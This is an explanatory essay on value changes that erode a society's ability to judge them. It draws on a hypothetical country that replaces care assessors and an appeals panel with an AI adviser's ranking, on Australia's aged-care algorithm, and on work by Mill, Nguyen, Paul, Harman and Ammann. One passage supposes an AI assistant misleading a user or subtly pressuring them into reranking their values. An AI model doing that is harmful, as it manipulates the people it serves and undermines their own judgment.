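# Value changes that weaken the ability to judge them

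## What does it mean for a change in values to weaken the ability to judge it?

People and societies change their values over time. Usually the people who live through a change, or their children, can look back on it, argue about whether it was a mistake, and sometimes undo it. But some changes make this harder because they leave fewer people able to find out whether the new value is good or bad. For example, a convert may drop every friend who does not share the new faith, or a government may proclaim a national ideal and close the newspapers that criticise it.

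Two invented countries illustrate the problem. In country A, law and custom expect grown children to house their ageing parents or pay for their care. A debates this duty for several years, in parliament, in the press and at home, and then drops it. Country B keeps the duty and also offers publicly funded home care. Trained assessors used to decide who deserved that care most, and an appeals panel heard complaints. B now accepts an AI adviser's ranking instead. The ranking places most applicants about where the assessors would have, and the main difference is that it gives loneliness less weight. Because the ranking seems to make them unnecessary, B closes the appeals panel and stops training assessors.

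By any ordinary measure A has changed more. The claim to be tested is that B's change may nevertheless be the worse one.

### Values and value change

Shalom Schwartz's definition of values is the most influential in psychology, according to the philosopher Ibo van de Poel in *Understanding value change* (2022). Schwartz defines values as beliefs about desirable end states or behaviour that apply across situations, guide how people choose and evaluate, and are ordered by importance. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with an AI assistant, follows Schwartz in distinguishing values from shallow preferences that operate only in specific instances. Wanting tea this morning is a preference, while the conviction that old people should not be left alone is a value because it affects both where someone buys a house and how they vote. A value, then,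 is a lasting standard that a person or a society uses to judge what is good, right or worth pursuing.

Schwartz holds that there are ten basic values, that they are universal, and that only their relative importance can change. Sociologists tend to see values as a society's shared ideas of the good, which individuals cannot simply ignore because other people expect them to comply. This view allows more kinds of change, and van de Poel lists four. A new value can arise, an old one can take on a new meaning, its importance can shift, or the number of people who hold it can grow or shrink. In country A, most people who held a certain duty no longer do. In country B, the meaning of the word "deserving" has changed slightly, which is easier to miss.

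A society's values can also differ from the personal values of its members. Van de Poel cites an example from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Female genital cutting is widespread in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, although surveys there find low support for it. If a custom is difficult or taboo to discuss, people may conform because they each believe that everyone else approves. A society can therefore keep a value that hardly any of its members hold, as long as they do not learn what their neighbours think.

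Value change is a lasting change in such standards. The glossary entry for *value change* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, also includes changes in how people rank their values, whether within one lifetime or between generations. A new belief about facts or a new choice of means is not a value change. If A had dropped the duty because it learned that nurses keep old people healthier than their own children do, its standard, the parents' health, would not have changed. In the example as told, the citizens of A no longer think that children owe this care at all.

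A sceptic might reply that this too is a change of means, towards some deeper and fixed end such as human happiness. The reply is weak because one can always propose such an end, and an end that fits every possible change does not explain any of them.

### The capacity to judge a value

Evaluative capacity is the set of faculties and institutions people use to judge values. In individuals, it consists of reasoning, moral perception and the willingness to reconsider.

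Reasoning, the most familiar of these, lets a person see that two principles conflict or that a conclusion does not follow. Moral perception is the ability to notice what matters in a case before any argument begins. Sharma and colleagues borrow the term "valueception" for something close to it, the capacity to sense directly what matters to oneself. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might mislead this person about the facts, such as by describing the forest as degraded scrubland. Or the person might have the facts right but gradually come to rank economic need above a forest they cared about, because of pressure from the conversation that they did not notice. Checking the facts would not reveal the second error.

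The willingness to reconsider is different again. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit corrects the temperature of a room but never changes its own setting. The organisational theorist Chris Argyris called this kind of correction "single-loop learning" and questioning the setting itself "double-loop learning". He thought highly skilled professionals were often very good at single-loop learning and bad at double-loop learning, because they had rarely failed and so became defensive and screened out criticism when something went wrong. Evaluative capacity is thus not the same as competence, since B's ranking could become steadily more accurate by its own standard without anyone examining that standard.

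Losing a skill does not always reduce this capacity. People who navigate by GPS may forget how to steer by the stars, and Sharma and colleagues do not count that as disempowering. They think a lost skill matters when people needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what they value or to act on it. They also do not treat deference as bad in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to hand authority to someone else. Their study measures something narrower than capacity. Someone too busy to write to the planning office may let an AI draft a letter that misstates their view of the forest, but they keep all the abilities they had before.

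Anthropic's guidelines for its AI model Claude offer a test for when dependence becomes harmful. People rightly rely on a good doctor or an encyclopaedia without being able to verify what they learn. This reliance is healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust would respond to signs that it was not. By this test, listening to the AI adviser harms B's citizens only when they can no longer tell whether it deserves their trust.

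No individual can do all of this alone, so evaluative capacity is partly institutional. Reporters uncover cases that most citizens would never encounter. Courts and appeals panels hear people who have fared badly and must give reasons for their rulings. Opposition parties benefit from finding faults, and schools train the people who will be making these judgments in thirty years. *The Epistemology of Democracy* compares three models of how democracies come to know things and argues for the one developed by the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a kind of ongoing experiment. His model includes participants who know different things, discussion alongside voting, and feedback through elections and protests. B's appeals panel provided this kind of feedback on a small scale.

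The individual and institutional parts of the ability to judge depend on each other. If the members of an appeals panel have never learned to assess a frail person's needs, they can only check that someone filled in the form correctly. An experienced assessor may see the mistake clearly but have no panel to report it to.

### Contestable and self-sealing change

A value change is contestable if it leaves intact people's ability to judge it, so that they can still criticise and reverse it, and self-sealing if it weakens that ability. A's change is contestable because the newspapers that argued for the duty still appear, and a party that wants to restore it can stand for election. B's change is at least partly self-sealing.

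To be self-sealing, the change in values must itself cause the loss of capacity. In the example, B closes its panel because it has accepted the ranking. If B had closed the panel in an unrelated budget cut, the change in values would not have been self-sealing, even though B would have lost the same capacity.

The term comes from the study of beliefs. *On Epistemic Black Holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2023) applies it to pseudosciences and conspiracy theories whose defence mechanisms protect them against counterevidence and criticism. The most extreme cases posit intelligent agents who deliberately evade detection and so sabotage any investigation into whether they exist. The protection of a value need not come from its content. Nothing in B's ranking forbids anyone to question it, but B no longer produces people who could.

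A change can be self-sealing whether or not the new value is mistaken. Loneliness, for example, may have counted for too much under the old assessors. A self-sealing change can also be legitimate or illegitimate, meaning acceptable or unacceptable because of how it came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* centres its argument on this distinction.

Sealing comes in degrees. A change may damage one institution or most of them, and the damage may be quick or slow to repair. B could reopen its panel within months, but if it waits until the last trained assessors have retired, it will have nobody to teach their successors.

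Australia has a system that resembles B's but is only partly sealed. Since November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much support an older person receives for care at home. A human assessor conducts the interview but cannot change the result, even when it looks clinically wrong. Against expert advice, the government removed the power to override the algorithm, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, from April 2026. An error of one support level can make a difference of 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year. Applicants may appeal, and about 800 had asked for a review when the article appeared, though they often did not know the reasoning behind their score.

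So Australia closed one route of correction and obscured another, but people used the routes that stayed open. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees the federal administration, reported that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness and consistency, and called for a law allowing assessors to override it, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The opposition attacked the government over the findings, and ministers promised an independent review. A Senate committee then urged the same change in the law, Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* notes that the ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results are clinically sound, so the case does not show that assessors judge better than the algorithm. It is also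 doubtful that Australians have changed their values at all, since many refuse to accept the score as the measure of what a person deserves. In country B, by contrast, people have accepted the score as that measure.

### Large, costly and entrenched changes

A change in values can be large without being self-sealing. Its size depends on how far the standard moves and how much of life it affects. In one of van de Poel's main examples, the contraceptive pill helped to change sexual morality. That change was large, yet people have argued about it ever since.

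A change can also be very hard to reverse and still be open to criticism. Ten years after A drops its duty, families will have moved into smaller homes and the state will have built nursing homes. Restoring the duty would be expensive and might be politically hopeless, but anyone in A can still say that dropping it was wrong and give reasons that other people can follow. The American pension programme Social Security is an example. No legal barrier protects it from repeal, as Levinson and Sachs (2015) explain in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*. The programce created a large group of beneficiaries who defend it, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended. Its critics can publish freely, though they mostly lose the political fights over it.

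Legal entrenchment is a third case. Levinson and Sachs write that entrenchment, in the most general sense, means that political change has become harder than it otherwise would or should be. Formal entrenchment works through legal rules, such as the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. Such a rule can stop a majority from changing a constitutional clause, but citizens can still spend decades explaining why the clause is a bad one.

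Some entrenchment does weaken the means of criticism, though, which makes the distinction less clear. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply curtailed collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats, but exempted all the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs read this as an attempt to weaken the opposition through labour law. They concede that counting such indirect methods as entrenchment makes it harder to distinguish from ordinary politics. The same difficulty partly applies to self-sealing change, because every political victory leaves the losers a little weaker. A workable test is whether, besides the vote, the losers have lost the organisations, information and skills they would need to make their case again.

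The US Supreme Court came close to this test in 1938, when it upheld a ban on shipping skimmed milk mixed with other fats. In a footnote, included in the National Constitution Center's *United States v. Carolene Products Co. (1938)*, Justice Harlan Stone raised the possibility of stricter review for laws that restrict the political processes "which can ordinarily be expected to bring about repeal of undesirable legislation". His examples included limits on voting, spreading information, political organisations and peaceable assembly. Stone left the question open, but his reasoning was that a bad law about milk is tolerable partly because voters can get it repealed, and laws that restrict those processes weaken that remedy. The footnote covers only statutes and public processes, so it would not apply to a country whose citizens kept every political right but had lost the habit of asking whether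 a ranking was fair.

### Three suspected causes

Dependence on AI advice could be one reason a country drifts into B's position. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, some participants stopped evaluating what the AI produced and then came to rely on it more. The students were writing code, so it is an open question whether anything similar happens with values.

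Another is weaker critical reasoning. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgment in a single instance, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgment and learning. It raises the concern that a decline in critical thinking may spread beyond the tasks people do with AI and affect how they evaluate information in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports a similar concern that critical judgment will gradually erode across whole societies as they delegate more decisions.

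The last possible cause is the loss of dissent. People can reason well and still miss a mistake if nobody around them sees the matter differently. In B, the people most likely to object were the assessors, who met the applicants face to face, and the panel members, who heard from applicants the assessors had turned down. AI is only one possible source of each of these losses. A revered priesthood can make people dependent, rote teaching can dull their reasoning, and a one-party state can silence dissent.

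## How can a new value stop people from examining it?

In a self-sealing change, the new value weakens people's ability to judge it, which can happen in at least five ways. People may stop exercising an ability the new value gives them no reason to use, or stop noticing whatever the value leaves out. The value may come with a ban on considering alternatives. Its holders may take every criticism as proof that they are right. Or the value may determine who gets to judge it.

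### Disuse

John Stuart Mill described what disuse does to people while answering an objection to his theory. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he holds that actions are right in so far as they promote happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics called this a doctrine fit for pigs. Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who know both prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. He thought that such people rank the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings far above those of the body. He discounted a fool's disagreement because the fool knows only the bodily pleasures.

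Mill denied that people who know both higher and lower pleasures are making a choice when they seem to choose the lower, an objection based on the many people who start life enthusiastic about everything noble and become lazy and selfish as they get older. He wrote that before they give themselves over to the lower pleasures, they have "already become incapable of the other". He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which hostile influences can kill but which also dies from lack of nourishment. In most young people it dies quickly if their work and company give them no occasion to use it. Their later preference is therefore no evidence about which pleasure is better.

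Suppose a young doctor joins a clinic that prizes short waiting times, and she comes to share that value. She cuts her conversations with patients to six minutes. At first she knows what she is giving up, because she can tell when someone who complains of a headache is frightened of something else. Without practice she gets worse at this. Ten years later a colleague asks her whether longer conversations would be worth the wait, and she answers honestly that patients rarely have anything more to tell. Her experience makes the answer sound reliable, but she can no longer tell when a patient has more to say.

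The doctor's new value came first and caused the disuse, but in Mill's account a dull job and dull company kill the capacity before the preference changes. That alone would not make the change self-sealing, since the new value did not cause the loss. In practice, the loss and the new preference probably reinforce each other, because someone who has lost the taste for reading has little reason to make time for it.

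Mill's test also disqualifies more people than he may have wanted. His judges must still be able to enjoy both pleasures, so a scholar who has not danced for thirty years may be as poor a judge of dancing as the dancer is of scholarship. Benjamin Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, points out that Plato makes almost the same argument in the *Republic*, where only the wise can rank the pleasures because only they have experienced every kind. This assumes a lot about the wise. By this reasoning, contentment is weak evidence for a new value when people can no longer appreciate the old one, and also for an old value when they have never tried anything else.

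### Narrowed attention

The clinic's value came with a number, the waiting time, and numbers can do a different kind of harm. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, gives three conditions for value capture. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit and usually simplified version, such as a score. Third, that version comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, and they do not adapt it to themselves. A relative of Nguyen's toured Europe with two friends who wore step counters. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

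People can use a number without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel better in their body may count steps for a few months, ask whether the counting has helped, and stop if it hasn't. In capture, people don't ask whether the number is helping. The change is hardest to notice in what Nguyen calls application capture, where people keep describing their values in the old words. A scholar may say throughout her career that she cares about truth, while she judges each of her articles by how often others cite it. If a friend asks whether her values have changed, she will sincerely say no.

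Nguyen mainly objects that such values fit people badly. A large institution needs measures that staff anywhere can apply in the same way, so it strips out whatever depends on context. A teacher can write different comments for a future nurse and a future journalist. Grades can't be tailored in this way, but an admissions officer can sort thousands of them in a spreadsheet. Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, whose history of American grading Nguyen cites, argue that schools standardised grades so that administrators and employers could use them more easily.

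People can still examine a value that fits them badly, however. Nguyen calls the loss of that ability value collapse. What people value affects what they look at and how closely. An explicit value sharply defines what counts, and people give little attention to anything else. According to the University of British Columbia's *Value Capture and Value Collapse* (2020), the abstract of a lecture by Nguyen, they can so cut themselves off from experiences that might have helped their values evolve. The abstract of a later lecture, the University of Oslo's *Value Collapse* (2022), adds that an explicit value makes the question of what matters look settled. For example, a student who cares only about her grade average picks courses in which she expects to do well and never takes the strange seminar that might have changed her mind about what an education is for.

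The researcher Nora Ammann connects this to the way people correct mistakes. Few people can fully state what they value on the first attempt, so they have to notice where the statement is wrong and improve it. Ammann borrows the term "error metabolism" for this process. But people can learn only from the errors they notice, and a metric draws their attention away from what it omits. Grade averages, for example, omit wisdom, curiosity and a sense of civic duty, so a school that steers by grades could lose all three without its averages falling.

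Her example from AI is the screening of job applications. A human recruiter who reads two hundred applications with a checklist may come across an odd one and realise that the firm should look for something else. An AI system that ranks applicants by the same checklist is better at finding people who fit it and passing over people who do not, so the recruiter loses the chance to reconsider the checklist. If the people the firm hires do well, it will probably conclude that its criteria work, although it never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done.

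Ammann does not claim that explicit criteria always narrow attention, and she allows that a better way of finding errors could compensate when they do. For example, a firm could interview a few randomly chosen rejected applicants, or instruct the system to pick out applicants whom the checklist describes poorly. The danger comes from using only the checklist to judge whether the checklist is any good.

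Nguyen's own career is evidence both for and against his theory. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says he took up philosophy because he loved questions such as the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments by status. He became obsessed with moving up and started to write philosophy that bored him. So even people whose job is to examine values are vulnerable. But he noticed the change because he was bored. According to SuperSummary's summary, his 2026 book *The Score* describes value collapse as a feedback loop that becomes nearly impossible to escape. His own escape suggests that this is too strong, because a ranking can direct people's attention without stopping them from feeling boredom or pain.

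That safeguard works best when the people who hold the value also suffer its bad effects. In country B, the officials who rely on the AI adviser's ranking don't spend their own evenings alone, so they would not learn from their daily lives that the ranking gives loneliness too little weight.

### A ban on alternatives

Some values come with an instruction not to reconsider them. In *Playfulness Versus Epistemic Traps*, Nguyen (2022) describes a "deference trap", a system of beliefs and values that requires unthinking obedience to a leader, and an "apathy trap", which leaves its followers too unmotivated to reflect. *Epistemic health, epistemic immunity and epistemic inoculation* uses a broader term, epistemic immunity, for how strongly a person, community or nation resists activities such as questioning certain ideas or believing certain sources.

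Some of this resistance is sensible. A recovering gambler is right not to debate every evening whether one small bet would hurt. But he can explain his refusal to a friend, who can check whether his reasons are good. A follower whose only reason is that the leader forbids the question can't give a friend any way to check whether refusing is sensible.

In a thought experiment set in the distant future, humanity has built AI far more capable than people, has kept it on humanity's side, and now has time to work out what it really values. Every person could, in principle, go through a perfect process of reflection. A value system is good for a person if it is at least half as good as the one she would reach by that process, and bad if it is at most 1% as good. It is viral for her if merely considering it makes her more than 50% likely to adopt it permanently. A trap is a value system that is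 both viral and bad.

Humanity then has two goals: most people should consider at least one good value system within the next billion years, and fewer than half of those who do should also consider a trap. The first goal requires something like a duty to listen, under which anyone who hears of a value system that might be much better than their own should consider it. Mill's case for free discussion also supports such a duty. But the only safe way to treat a trap is not to consider it, so people would have to tell good viral values from bad viral ones without considering either. They could not just avoid everything viral, because the best values may well be viral too, if it is generally easier to convince people of what is true.

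One proposed solution to the problem in the thought experiment is for an AI system to simulate people as they consider an argument, and flag the argument if it works by exploiting a weakness in the brain instead of giving a reason. Another is to use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing why, to show that a value system has some desirable property while keeping the system itself hidden. Both proposals require people to agree in advance on what counts as a good reason or a desirable property. A sceptical reader objected to the first proposal that people can come to hold a value in too many legitimate ways for anyone to list beforehand.

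No value system in history clearly meets the 50% definition. Christianity and Islam have won billions of followers, partly through state power and partly through their own appeal, yet most people can hear a sermon from another religion without converting. People also disobey their own values and read what they believe they should not read. Much stronger methods of persuasion could remove both limits, but for now the strict form of the trap is hypothetical. Ordinary bans on examining a value do exist, and they work on some people some of the time.

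One reply to the thought experiment is that a trap's irreversibility matters more than its badness, so researchers should try to measure whether a person could still be brought out of a value system. A practical advantage is that they can study this without knowing which values are good. Badness still matters, because an inescapable good value would do far less harm than an inescapable bad one, but people who held the good value would have trouble telling which kind they had.

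Another reply limits the duty to listen by saying that people should consider a new value system only if it also includes a duty to keep listening. This rule would exclude a sect that forbids its members to read outside books. The rule's proposer suspected that subtler value systems would get past it, and more ordinary ones certainly would. The two travellers with step counters, for example, were never forbidden to think about opera. The rule would also exclude some people worth hearing, such as members of a strict religious order who have given up reconsidering their vows but know a lot about living on little money.

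### Criticism heard as confirmation

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only to the extent that observations could refute it. By his standard, people who protect a theory from every possible refutation are doing pseudoscience. A chapter of Maarten Boudry's *Here be Dragons* (2011), based on work with Johan Braeckman, distinguishes two forms of such protection. An immunising strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to shield a belief system. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the system's own structure. Boudry adds that the two are often hard to separate, because a theory and the excuses its defenders make for it tend to develop together.

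Conspiracy theories show how this protection can build up from reasonable thinking. A detective should not drop a case because the first searches turn up nothing, and a real culprit might plant evidence to frame someone innocent. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) concedes that no clear line separates this reasoning from paranoia. A leader can go further by warning followers that outsiders will try to discredit the movement with false evidence. When critics publish evidence against the leader, the followers see a prediction come true and trust the leader more. Nguyen takes this mechanism from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it evidential pre-emption. Its weakness, according to Boudry and Hofhuis, is that it is arbitrary, because if missing evidence counts in favour of one hidden enemy, it counts equally in favour of any number of others.

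Protecting a claim from refutation is not in itself a fault. Philosophers of science have largely given up the simple version of Popper's criterion, because successful sciences also protect their central claims with auxiliary assumptions that can be blamed when a prediction fails. Boudry follows the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos in asking whether a new assumption does anything besides save the theory. If it leads to no progress of any kind, the research is degenerating.

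Much of this is different for values. No observation can refute the claim that grown children owe their parents care. All values would fail Popper's test of falsifiability, so failing it cannot be what is wrong with the self-sealing ones. For values, the place of contrary evidence is largely taken by criticism, including the regrets and complaints of people who have to live with them. Criticism is easier to turn against the person who offers it than factual evidence is, because a value already provides a standard for judging people, including its critics.

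A new value can stop people from examining it by making criticism count in its favor. A regiment, for example, might come to prize toughness above everything else. Its officers would then take a recruit's complaint that the training is cruel as a sign of weakness, and weakness as a sign that the training is not yet hard enough. More complaints would be more reason to go on. The officers can dismiss complaints without making any further claim that a journalist could check, whereas a conspiracy theorist has to add a factual claim about the critics, for instance that somebody pays them.

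But people who discount criticism in this way are sometimes right. Abolitionists, for example, had good reason to think that slaveholders complained about abolition because it threatened their interests. People are still open to examining a value if they can name an objection, from anyone, that they would count against it. An officer meets this test if he would reconsider after decorated veterans called the training pointless, but not if he would conclude that they had gone soft too.

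Mill's argument about disuse looks a little suspicious in this light. When someone who has known both pleasures chooses the lower, Mill attributes the choice to either weakness of character or the earlier loss of a capacity, so he has an answer to every counterexample. The appeal to a lost capacity is respectable only if someone can establish the loss separately, for instance by testing whether the doctor still recognises frightened patients. Inferring the loss from her preference alone would be an immunising strategy.

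### Judges who depend on what they judge

A new value can also change who can judge it. Before *US News & World Report* began to rank American law schools, the schools pursued different missions. Some trained academic researchers, some trained corporate lawyers, and some served poor communities nearby. Applicants read about the schools, visited them and had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Nguyen draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that after the rankings appeared, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school. The ranking depends mainly on the entering students' grades and test scores and on the graduates' employment rate. Schools that kept a mission outside this formula fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave up their original missions.

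The people in this story depend on the ranking in different ways. A dean who privately thinks it is nonsense may still have to chase it because her budget is at stake. She knows what is wrong with it and can say so when she retires, or if someone pays her to speak freely. A lawyer who chose his school by the ranking, and now hires by it, may have no objection to raise even if he is paid to speak freely, because he never learned another way to choose.

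A new value can stop people from examining it without anyone planning that result. Nguyen mentions a trap nobody designed, in which people with mistaken beliefs pick unreliable experts, who then strengthen the mistake. Values can work the same way through ordinary hiring. A department that prizes publications in certain journals appoints people who have them, and those people sit on the next appointment committee. They are likely to think that the system rewards merit, and the evidence they see appears to support that belief.

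Plato's *Laws* gives an unusually clear example. In a passage Gibbs cites, music is excellent to the extent that it pleases people of superior virtue and education. A few pages earlier, Plato says that children must be trained to habitually like what they ought to like. Since anyone who completes this training will approve of the music, disapproval shows a gap in the person's education.

Mill's test relies on competent judges, the people who know both sides, and he thought their verdict was final. If everyone has grown up under the new value for two generations, there may be no such people left.

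Every profession trains the people who judge its work, and patients would not be safer if surgeons stopped examining other surgeons. Depending on such judges prevents people from examining a value only when nobody trained differently can get a hearing. In the case of law schools, two outsiders, the sociologists Espeland and Sauder, documented much of what the rankings had done. Their careers did not depend on a law school's rank.

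### How the routes reinforce one another

In Country B, one kind of damage leads to the next. Because the ranking gives loneliness little weight, officials stop asking applicants about it. Those who could once tell a lonely applicant from a quiet one lose that skill, and newer staff never learn it. When the government wants to know whether the ranking works, it asks these officials, who have learned that good work means agreeing with the ranking. When a daughter writes that her father sees nobody from Monday to Friday, she seems to them to be asking for special treatment, which the ranking was supposed to end. Someone soon proposes that the office stop accepting such letters, and this seems like a sensible way to save time.

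Intelligence and effort do not necessarily help people examine a new value. Nguyen describes an "insensitivity trap", in which people write off whole areas of life as worthless. His example is a businessman who cares only about money and reflects hard on the biases that make him a worse investor, but never on why his life contains nothing except investments. Members of echo chambers, groups that have learned to distrust all outsiders, also often analyse new information intensely. Nguyen thinks this kind of misdirected thought is harder to recognise than a simple failure to think. If he is right, a value that makes the alternatives look boring may be better protected than one that comes with an open ban, because a ban draws attention to what it forbids.

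The links between the routes also make repair harder. If B reopened its appeals panel and filled it with people who had trained on the ranking, they would probably uphold most of the results, and the government could then cite their rulings as independent support. The panel would need retired assessors, or people from a country that had never used the ranking.

Nguyen suggests intellectual playfulness, the habit of trying out other systems of belief for fun, as a defense against such traps. A serious inquirer starts with the alternatives that seem most plausible, but a trap has already distorted what seems plausible. Someone who explores for pleasure doesn't have to start there. Nguyen admits that such people explore only where they expect to enjoy themselves, and few would expect to enjoy exploring the loneliness of old people.

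## By what standard can a change in values be judged, if the standard changes too?

Suppose country B surveys its citizens ten years after adopting the ranking, and nine in ten say it picks out the people who deserve care better than the assessors did. They are judging by an idea of what people deserve that they learned from the ranking. Before the change, most of them would have said the opposite, because they still thought loneliness should count for more. The government can't easily tell which answer to believe, because a value change also changes the standard by which people would judge it. This is called the standpoint problem.

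### The vampires' advice

In Oxford University Press' *Vampires and life decisions*, the philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates the problem by imagining a one-time chance to become a vampire. The change is painless and permanent. The new vampire gains great strength and intense new sensations, sleeps in a coffin, and drinks blood from humanely farmed animals. All the chooser's friends, who used to share her interests and views, have already accepted. They tell her that they love it and would never go back, but that a mere human can't understand why.

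The chooser can't know what being a vampire is like until she becomes one. Paul thinks the choice is also difficult because the bite would change what the chooser cares about. She would assess the decision differently before and after the bite, and Paul does not say which assessment should count. Paul suggests that people decide based on whether they want to discover who they will become. A curious person can use this advice, but B can't use it to judge whether its change was a mistake.

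The friends' enthusiasm is evidence only if they would be less enthusiastic about a bad transformation. Suppose the chooser thinks becoming a vampire is equally likely to be good or bad. If 90% of vampires would recommend a good transformation and 30% would recommend a bad one, a friend's recommendation is three times as likely if the transformation is good, so it should raise her confidence from 50% to 75%. But if the bite makes 90% of vampires recommend it in either case, her confidence should stay at 50%, however many vampires recommend it. B's survey has the same weakness to the extent that the ranking taught people to approve of it.

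### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by asking how they will feel about it later. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman describes having to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work.

This reasoning can go badly wrong, though it seems sensible. A drug might warp someone's perceptions so that he makes terrible choices and seriously harms himself, yet remains happy that he took it. If he knew this beforehand, he would not count his future gladness as a reason to take the drug.

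The drug is an easy case because the gladness is unreasonable. Harman argues that even reasonable gladness can mislead. A girl who has a baby at fourteen will love the child and prefer that it exists, and Harman thinks this preference is reasonable even though the girl should have waited. If she waits instead, she will love a different child later and be glad she waited, so her future gladness supports either choice.

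Asking which choice would make a person gladder doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who can barely support her four children. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Mary would be intensely glad of the fifth child once it existed, but only mildly glad to have been prudent, even though not having the child was the right choice.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to the principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will not by then be in a worse position to know or evaluate things. A parallel principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, for example when a person comes to love someone new.

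The condition that the person not be in a worse position to evaluate matters a great deal for self-sealing change. Harman's young mother meets it, since she judges as well as she ever did and has simply become attached to her child. The doctor who can no longer tell when a patient is frightened does not, so her approval of short conversations would be poor evidence even if Reflection for Desires were true.

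One of Harman's examples comes close to combining the two problems. Someone who enjoys challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. He knows that the army would make him more respectful of authority, and that he would then be glad he had joined. Harman thinks that his later gladness is not a good reason to join. It may be an even worse reason than she suggests, because he would lose the habit of challenging authority, which he would need to ask whether the army had been good for him.

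Later approval can still be evidence that a choice was good. In Harman's example, she is glad she worked on her paper because finishing it was better, which is also why working was the right choice. Her gladness is therefore a sign that she chose well. She says gladness would not be such a sign if it were unreasonable, or if it came from misleading evidence, attachment to a person, or an inability to identify with who one would otherwise have been. A change in values can easily produce gladness of this last kind.

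Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman can rationally rely on what mothers tell her about motherhood, even if she can't imagine it herself. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because their gladness that their own children exist influences what they say. The vampires' friend could likewise ask each of them why they approve, and an answer like "I sleep better" would be more useful to her than "I wouldn't be myself without it".

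In *Transforming Others* (2015), the philosopher Dana Howard applies the argument to choices people make for others. Howard retells a supposedly true story about an old man from a family of French circus clowns. When he was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and in old age he blessed his father for it. Howard thinks the father could not justify the act by predicting this gratitude. People who choose for someone else must compare that person's attitudes in all the relevant futures, not just in the one the chooser prefers. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the son would hardly have wished that his father had broken them.

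Howard and Harman disagree about whether hearing parents should give a deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that lets many deaf people perceive speech. Harman thinks they should because it is worse to be deaf, even though a deaf adult can reasonably be glad to be deaf. Howard is not convinced that it is worse. So Harman relies on a judgment about which life is better instead of on the child's later preferences, but people disagree about that judgment too.

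### Three ways to fall in love with jazz

Nora Ammann answers the standpoint problem by asking how a person came to hold a new value instead of whether the value is good. On this basis, she calls value changes legitimate or illegitimate, terms she borrows from political philosophy. Similarly, a government that won a fair election is legitimate even if its budget is bad.

She describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is so bored at a concert that he falls asleep, but his friend loves the music, so he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. It is hard work at first, and he could give up at any time, but eventually he appreciates jazz as deeply as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion, including psychoactive drugs, to make every member love it. Finley has no opinion about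 jazz until a recommender system, software that selects what a user sees next, starts to suggest videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed with jazz, going to concerts and reading books about it.

Since all three end up with the same value, the merits of jazz can't explain why Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's does not. Ammann thinks the difference is how far each person directed the process and whether they could still "course-correct", meaning slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychological weaknesses.

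Finley's case is harder to judge. Finley did not set out to discover anything, the company probably designed the system more for profit than to broaden anyone's taste, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody drugged or threatened Finley. Ammann concludes that the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She proposes self-determination as a starting point for a theory of legitimacy, which she says may come in degrees.

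A change can also meet one part of her criterion without meeting the other. Finley did little to direct the change but may be quite able to correct it. Turning off the recommendations for a month would be one way to find out. If Finley then listens to other things, or finds some of the famous records dull, Finley can still judge jazz, whatever started the interest.

### Learning to value something

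Daniel is what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls an aspirant, someone who is working to acquire a value but so far only partly understands it. Callard's *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) begins with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from values she already has, she has only worked out what she was committed to and has not really changed. If it does not follow from them, it must have come from chance or from other people, so the change is not her own doing. Either way, people seem unable to give themselves new values.

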